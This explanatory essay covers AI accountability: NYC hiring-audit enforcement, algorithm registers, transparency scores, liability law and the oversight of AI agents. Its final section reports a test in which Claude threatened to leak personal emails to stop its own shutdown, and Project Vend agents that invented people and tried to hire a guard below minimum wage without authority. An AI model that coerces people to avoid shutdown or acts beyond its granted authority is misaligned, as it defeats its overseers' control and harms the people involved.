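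For tools that give scores, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group scoring above the median, whatever score the employer requires. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 above the median. Their impact ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them come from one group, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

Auditors may also use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group.

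Pooling audit data makes it hard to learn about any particular employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to contain some of the same underlying results. Sharing results this way is lawful, but an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company's own hiring.

### Deciding whether the law applies

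For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. In the audits, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

These figures do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

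Suppose an employer ranks people by three scores out of ten, with a weight of 30% for the software's score and 35% each for an interview and a work sample. The software's score has less weight than either of the others, so the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. But if nearly everyone gets an 8 for the interview and the work sample, while the software's scores run from 1 to 10, the software will decide most of the ranking.

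The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and doesn't have to tell anyone. If its website has no audit, the employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which from the website, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". This also makes the published results hard to interpret, because an employer with a poor audit has the strongest reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its software.

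The city could reduce this problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and to explain any claim that the law doesn't apply. A false statement would then be a breach that an inspector could prove. The AI Act already requires something similar from providers that claim its narrow-task exemption.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

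DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under Local Law 144 and so gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

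All 32 companies had already published an audit, because DCWP had taken them from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP therefore could not have found an employer in its review that had ignored the law entirely. According to DLA Piper, DCWP also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

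The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In testimony on a later bill, DCWP described its approach as "education-first". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to depend on complaints. But a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misdirected. Routing every call correctly would not solve the problem either, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software was involved.

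DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, technical help and checks that companies repeat their audits every year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations. The changes should help DCWP deal with the complaints it receives, but it is still unlikely to notice an employer that publishes nothing.

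### New York City since the audit

DCWP has become considerably more aggressive under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The agency lacked these skills when it reviewed the 32 companies.

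In October DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming an algorithm. DCWP also proposed a rule to make this explicit for the consumer-protection laws it enforces. In its largest case of the year, DCWP reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. DoorDash must also support a system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the agency. A similar system for hiring would let the city compare an employer's audit with what happened to its applicants.

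Other states have moved away from audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective October 2027, that requires employers to give applicants detailed notices about their hiring software but does not require an audit. Employers still have some reason to test for bias, because a court may consider those tests in a discrimination lawsuit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it. Unlike Local Law 144, the Illinois rule attaches a consequence to the discriminatory effect itself, but somebody still has to discover that effect.

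### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. A family could learn from such a list that a child-welfare agency uses a risk score, which they might otherwise never find out. A journalist could use it to find systems to investigate.

New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under another law, Local Law 35. The state Comptroller criticised the city's management of AI in 2023 and checked again in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across its agencies and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. Agencies decided for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

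The city replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. The record could reflect better reporting, more use of algorithms or both, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many tools the agencies left out. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the law required the city to create by June 2026, will assess the tools and take complaints. As of August, the city had budgeted six positions for it but had not announced any of its work.

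Britain had similar trouble with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which it made compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register contained only 33 records in January 2025.

A government has a better way to find entries missing from its register than a city inspecting private employers does, because it pays for much of the software itself. It could compare the register with its purchase records, or program its payment system to reject invoices for unregistered tools. Neither check would find software that an agency wrote itself or AI functions added in an update to an existing product.

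### Notices that people are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure to the people who encounter an AI system. Besides requiring chatbots to be identified and synthetic content to be marked, it requires deployers to tell people when a system analyses their emotions or sorts them by biometric data, such as facial features. The information must be clear and reach people no later than their first contact with the system.

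Some of these duties are much harder to check than the chatbot notice. A publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. If a news site carries no notice, null compliance is again a problem, because a reader can't tell whether a journalist wrote the article, an editor reviewed AI's work or the site broke the rule.

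Knowing that a chatbot is a machine also does little to help a customer who can't reach a person. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) explains that the rule DCWP proposed in October 2026 would require businesses both to identify automated customer service promptly and to let people transfer to a human in a single step. If no human was available, businesses would have to explain how to get help from one.

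Businesses would also keep machine-readable records of these conversations for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. An inspector could then count how often customers asked for a person and did not get one. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that the employees will solve many problems if they must follow a script or lack authority, and warns that the costs may raise prices.

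### Scoring developers on transparency

Researchers can put pressure on companies by ranking them on how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, worth one point each, including whether they reveal the sources of their training data and how people use their products.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall suggests that the earlier improvement was fragile, but it doesn't show that every developer became more secretive, because the index had also changed its indicators and added companies. In the 2025 edition, companies were particularly secretive about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after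 release.

The index cannot penalise anyone, and a customer might prefer a better model from a developer with a low score. IBM sells largely to other businesses, which may ask more questions about a supplier than the public does. The score also measures openness rather than safety, so a developer can earn a point for disclosing a test that its model failed.

### Audits of model developers

A hiring audit needs little more than a table of applicants and outcomes, but an auditor of a frontier developer may need to run an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, read internal test results and interview staff. The developer controls access to all of these, so the terms it sets largely determine what the auditor can find.

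Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models generally agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models. The developer chooses the evaluators and describes the results in a report to the AI Office. The developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

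California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. State legislators also considered two other bills in 2025. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct, but would not have required anyone to be audited. SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

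| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can examine | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Records from the employer or vendor, or test data | Publication, with no duty to change the tool |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The model and information that the developer provides | The AI Office receives the result and can investigate |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | The AI Office | The model, including its source code if necessary | The EU can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can impose a fine |
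| SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | The developer, from a list of approved bodies | Whatever the certifying body requires | No certificate, and so no legal protection |

In the three schemes that let the company choose its auditor, the company normally pays the auditor too. Under SB 813, a developer could have looked for the most lenient body on the list, although the attorney general could have withdrawn that body's approval. A lenient certificate can be worse than none, because an injured person would find it harder to win in court against a certified developer.

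The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

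The Gujarat regulator already had a limit for each pollutant and could punish factories that exceeded it. Local Law 144 has no such limit, so an honest auditor who found a ratio of 0.625 would only change the number on the employer's website. Repeating a measurement is also harder with AI if the developer has updated the model. An auditor could require the developer to preserve the tested version so a second evaluator could run the same tests and compare the results.

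## Who answers for the harm an autonomous decision causes?

An audit can reveal that a system harms people, but it doesn't compensate them. Liability is the legal duty to pay for someone's loss, and it often depends on showing that a person or company did something wrong. This can be hard to show when a system has learned its own rules.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what a learning machine does. He held that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary product, either the user or the manufacturer has this knowledge and control. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine keeps learning while in use, neither the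 user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that changes how it walks to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

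The argument depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this collision, but it could have predicted that some robots free to change their gait would run into people. Matthias rejects such statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular case. That seems too strict. A company that expects one robot in 10,000 to injure someone can limit the robots' speed or set money aside for victims without knowing which robot it will be.

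The law can also make someone pay without finding them at fault. An employer, for example, commonly has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. Such a rule settles who compensates the child, but not whether anyone deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his argument is weaker against a law that only assigns the cost.

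### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warned of a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling-water level in the steam generator, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them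 alone hides the choices of designers, managers and regulators.

After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator behind the wheel but not the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but she had not designed her job, which consisted mostly of watching a car drive itself.

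Civil courts can divide responsibility more evenly. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and assigned the other 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone while using Tesla's Autopilot. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it to punish the company. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the victims recovered it from the car's computer.

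### What a claimant has to prove

A person injured by an AI's decision needs a legal claim against a person or company, because they can't sue the AI itself. Each type of claim requires different evidence.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who usually has the most important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed them a duty of care, took too little care and so caused a loss | The company, in its design and test records |
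| Negligent misrepresentation | The company carelessly said something untrue, and they lost money by relying on it | The customer, if they saved the conversation |
| Contract | The company broke a promise and caused a loss | The company, which knows how it made the decision |
| Discrimination law | The decision treated them worse because of a protected trait such as race, or the system disadvantaged their group | The employer, lender or software firm, which has everyone's results |
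| EU product liability | A product was defective and caused an injury or another covered type of damage | The manufacturer, although a court can order it to disclose evidence |

In negligence cases, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a €20,000 test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a €5 million injury, the expected harm is €5,000, and a company could reasonably skip the test. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm rises to €50,000 and skipping the test looks negligent. A company that took reasonable care pays nothing, however severe the injury. To prove negligence, the injured person has to reconstruct this calculation from the company's own files.

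### A chatbot's promise

The simplest cases concern what a company's AI told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund.

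Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, when the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found every element of negligent misrepresentation: a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reliance and a loss. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that damages came to 650.88 Canadian dollars.

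Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so he could prove that the chatbot had made a false statement without learning how it worked. A borrower who is refused a loan has no such statement to show a court. The ruling in Moffatt's case also doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault.

### Who promised to decide

A contract claim can succeed without proof that an algorithm is inaccurate, if the company promised that a person would decide. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company cut off payment based on the tool's predictions instead of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

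In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, because the patients had Medicare Advantage plans and federal Medicare law overrode state rules on their coverage. He let the claims that UnitedHealth had breached its contract and its duty of good faith continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so a court could compare that promise with what the company did. The ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken the promise.

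The complaint's best-known figure shows how hard the alternative would be. The complaint alleged that patients won more than 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If 2 of every 1,000 refused patients appeal and nine in ten win, appeals reveal fewer than two wrong refusals per 1,000. The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate does not establish how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong, and those could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

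### Suing the software firm

In the United States, an applicant can sue over a hiring practice that has an adverse impact, also called "disparate impact", on a protected group. The employer can usually defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that does less harm.

Derek Mobley's case tests whether the software firm must also answer for the harm. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *Job application rejected at 1:30 AM* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 AM on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. Workday and the employers had the data that could show how the software treated other applicants.

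Mobley sued Workday in 2023. The company says its customers control their own hiring and its tools look only at job qualifications. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because the employers had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim for age discrimination.

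On 22 June 2026 she mostly rejected another attempt to end the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law survived, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. According to ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false*, one surviving claim is that the software used "proxy indicators", such as employment gaps, which could disadvantage people who had been ill.

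The judge also let people outside California use that state's law. The plaintiffs alleged that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated. But if the agent theory holds, a software firm could face claims covering thousands of employers at once, giving it a much stronger reason to test its product than any single customer has.

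A public authority can bring such a case for people who don't know they have one. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, without admitting wrongdoing. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan-default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also agreed to test its models and report to the attorney general's office, and refused students did not have to prove anything themselves. State cases like this have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

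### California bars one defence

In California, a company can no longer argue in a civil case that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI.

The rule may change the outcome of few cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of this defence succeeding and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to use it. Claimants must still prove every part of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. Lawmakers amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what companies could still argue.

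California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The maker of the galloping robot couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the robot acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the gallop. In a negligence case, that argument may work almost as well. A court could still find that nobody was careless, in which case nobody would have to pay for the harm.

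### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes further by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

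The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

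Information is not a product under the directive. This leaves room for argument about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The injured patient would say that the software was defective, and the provider might reply that the harm came from information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A manufacturer can't make a dangerous product acceptable by listing its possible faults in the manual. However, releasing a safer version doesn't by itself prove the old one was defective.

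### One injured visitor

Suppose that in 2027 Lena visits a friend who has just bought a new robot dog, and it runs into her on the stairs, breaking her wrist and her phone. Treatment costs her €3,000, she loses €4,000 in wages and the phone was worth €600, a total of €7,600. She can claim this even though she didn't buy the robot, and she may also get compensation for pain if her country's law allows it. If she used the phone only for work, she can't claim the €600. Her friend can't use the directive to recover the price of the robot.

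Lena can sue the robot's manufacturer and, if a defective software component caused the accident, the firm that supplied it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stores and ships the robots. A shop is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking.

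Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to an AI system that responsibility becomes fragmented. The directive deals with this by letting Lena recover her whole loss from any one of the liable companies. The companies can then argue among themselves about who should bear it.

Lena first has to give the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and her friend's account. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the robot's movement logs and records of how its gait had changed. It can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form an ordinary person can understand, while protecting trade secrets. Lena still has the burden of proof, but several presumptions make it easier to meet.

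| What Lena shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and its defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
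| Proof is excessively difficult despite the disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. Lena does not have to explain how the robot's model works to show that proof is too difficult, since the recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. But the manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that someone threw the robot down the stairs.

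The presumption based on safety rules will be less useful at first. According to the recitals, it covers a product that lacks legally required logging functions, but the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products don't apply until August 2028. Until then, Lena would have to find a breach of some other safety law, so postponing those rules also makes it harder for injured people to win compensation.

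The manufacturer may argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned to gallop later. That defence normally works for faults that develop after sale, but not for those caused by software within the manufacturer's control, including a learning algorithm. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For physical injuries, these rules largely close the gap that Matthias described.

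The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody, using the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was under its control, could have discovered the defect. Countries can remove this defence for some types of product. The defence would probably fail here, because researchers have long known that a learning system may find a harmful way to improve its score.

No contract or national law can cap the compensation. Lena has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the robot went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If an update or its own learning substantially changes the robot, the ten years start again.

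### Why the refused borrower gets nothing

Suppose a software fault makes the lender refuse an applicant who would certainly have repaid, and the applicant pays €2,000 more in interest to borrow elsewhere. The loss might be larger than the cost of Lena's treatment, and the defect might be much easier to prove, but the applicant cannot claim compensation under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its recitals state that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it.

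A refusal that caused a medically recognised psychological illness could count as an injury. The applicant would still have to show that the scoring software was less safe than the public can expect and that the refusal caused the illness.

Other laws may help, depending on why the lender refused. If it used personal data unlawfully, the GDPR lets the applicant claim compensation for the resulting loss. If it discriminated, equality law may apply. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal heard the case of a man who was refused credit partly because of his sex, first language, age and place of residence. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the credit company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

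An applicant has much weaker grounds for a claim if their data were correct and the model misjudged them without unlawful discrimination. There is no loan contract to enforce, and negligence law in many countries restricts claims for purely financial loss. Lenders are generally free to turn down good customers. Better evidence would therefore not help most of the eighty-eight applicants in every hundred who would have repaid, because their refusal was lawful.

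### The directive that the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. The directive would have applied when someone sued under national law for harm caused by another party's fault, including a company's careless use of AI.

Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They could also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to the AI's output if the claimant proved the fault, if the output had caused the damage, and if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For example, if a job applicant had shown that an employer ignored the software's instructions and that the software then rejected the applicant, the court could have presumed that ignoring the instructions led to the rejection.

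The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that more rules would add cost and uncertainty. The proposal also had a weakness, since claimants would still have had to prove fault.

Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that companies would now face different liability rules in every member state and that the outcome favoured large technology firms. Consumer groups also objected, though they had wanted a stronger law that didn't require proof of fault.

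The critics are right that the decision mainly hurts people whom the product liability directive doesn't cover. But the withdrawn proposal would have helped people prove only claims that national law already recognised. It would not have made it unlawful to refuse a good borrower.

### Lawsuits or rules

One clear advantage of liability over rules set in advance is that no official needs to predict the accident. A robot manufacturer knows more than a regulator about what its product might do. If the manufacturer must pay for every injury, it has a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions.

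That reason weakens if few victims win compensation. Suppose a €1 million safety measure would prevent €3 million of injuries. If every victim recovered their full loss, the company would save €2 million by adding the measure. If victims recovered only a quarter of the total, the company would pay €750,000 in compensation, which is less than the measure costs. The measure saves the company money only if victims would recover more than a third of their losses.

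Many losses from automated decisions are too small to justify a lawsuit. It makes no sense to spend €5,000 on a lawyer to recover €200. Collective claims like the one against Workday spread the cost, but someone first has to notice that the same system harmed many people.

Insolvency weakens liability further, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a start-up has €20 million and its product has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €10 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only 1% of €20 million, or €200,000. It would refuse to spend €1 million on removing the risk, even though this would prevent €10 million of expected damage. A larger claim for damages would not change its decision.

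Rules set in advance suit such cases better because an authority can demand the safety measure before anyone is hurt. The legal economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1984, adding that rules work less well when the regulator knows little about the risk. There is good reason to use both rules and liability for AI, because companies often know more than regulators, but some could never pay for the worst harm they might cause.

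### When insurers exclude AI

Insurance can solve part of the insolvency problem. If an insurer is willing to cover the risk, it pays the victims even when the company has gone bankrupt, and it can charge careless companies more.

Some insurers are now less willing to cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some business policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. An exclusion doesn't cancel the insured company's liability, but a victim who wins in court may find that the company can't pay.

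One reason for insurers to be cautious is that many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year. If the companies' failures are unrelated, it will usually receive between 4 and 16, which it can plan for. If all the companies rely on one model and fail together, the average is still ten, but it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion of claims in the other.

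Other insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These insurers have a reason to test a system before covering it, but they have few past claims from which to calculate a price.

Governments can also make insurance compulsory, as they commonly do for cars. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update caused the crash. The EU's new directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for victims who can't recover anything from an insolvent company, but doesn't require them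 to.

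## Can these measures control AI agents?

An AI agent keeps acting until it reaches its goal or someone interrupts it, unlike a lender's model, which scores one application and stops. To settle a customer's complaint, an agent might read an email, look up the order, send a refund and write to the supplier before a person sees any of it.

Small error rates add up over many actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Speed makes mistakes harder to stop. If the agent acts every ten seconds and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem, the agent takes another 30 actions in that time.

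Some of an AI agent's actions are irreversible. A bank can withdraw a loan refusal the next morning, but it can't unsend an email. Several companies may also share responsibility for the result of an agent's actions.

Agents also meet situations that nobody planned for. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to the emails of a simulated company. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the agent down, and it threatened to release personal information from the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown. Its instructions did not list every unacceptable way to pursue the goal, and no such list could be complete.

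### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked it. The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers through the office messaging system and change prices.

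The agent did parts of the job well. It found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused to supply harmful substances. But it sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

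Customers also talked it into many discounts. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up about 99% of the customers. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A reviewer who saw only one of these discounts might have taken it for good service, because the loss became obvious only across many sales.

On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic never found out exactly what triggered the episode.

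Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes much better results with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. However, several things changed at once, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

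Anthropic also put a second agent, with the title of CEO, in charge of the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the supervising agent approved 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop money just as discounts did. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A company that has one AI check another should therefore find out whether they make the same mistakes.

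Neither agent objected when an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, the shop agent also began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

The improvement did not carry over when Anthropic set up the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters tried to get things for free. The shop lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Good results among colleagues are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform when customers want to exploit it.

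### Ten hours of approvals a day

The most obvious remedy is to have a person approve every action. If an agent takes 1,200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take ten hours. That is more than one full-time employee can do in a day, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. Five-second reviews would take only 100 minutes in total, but nobody can judge a supplier's contract in five seconds.

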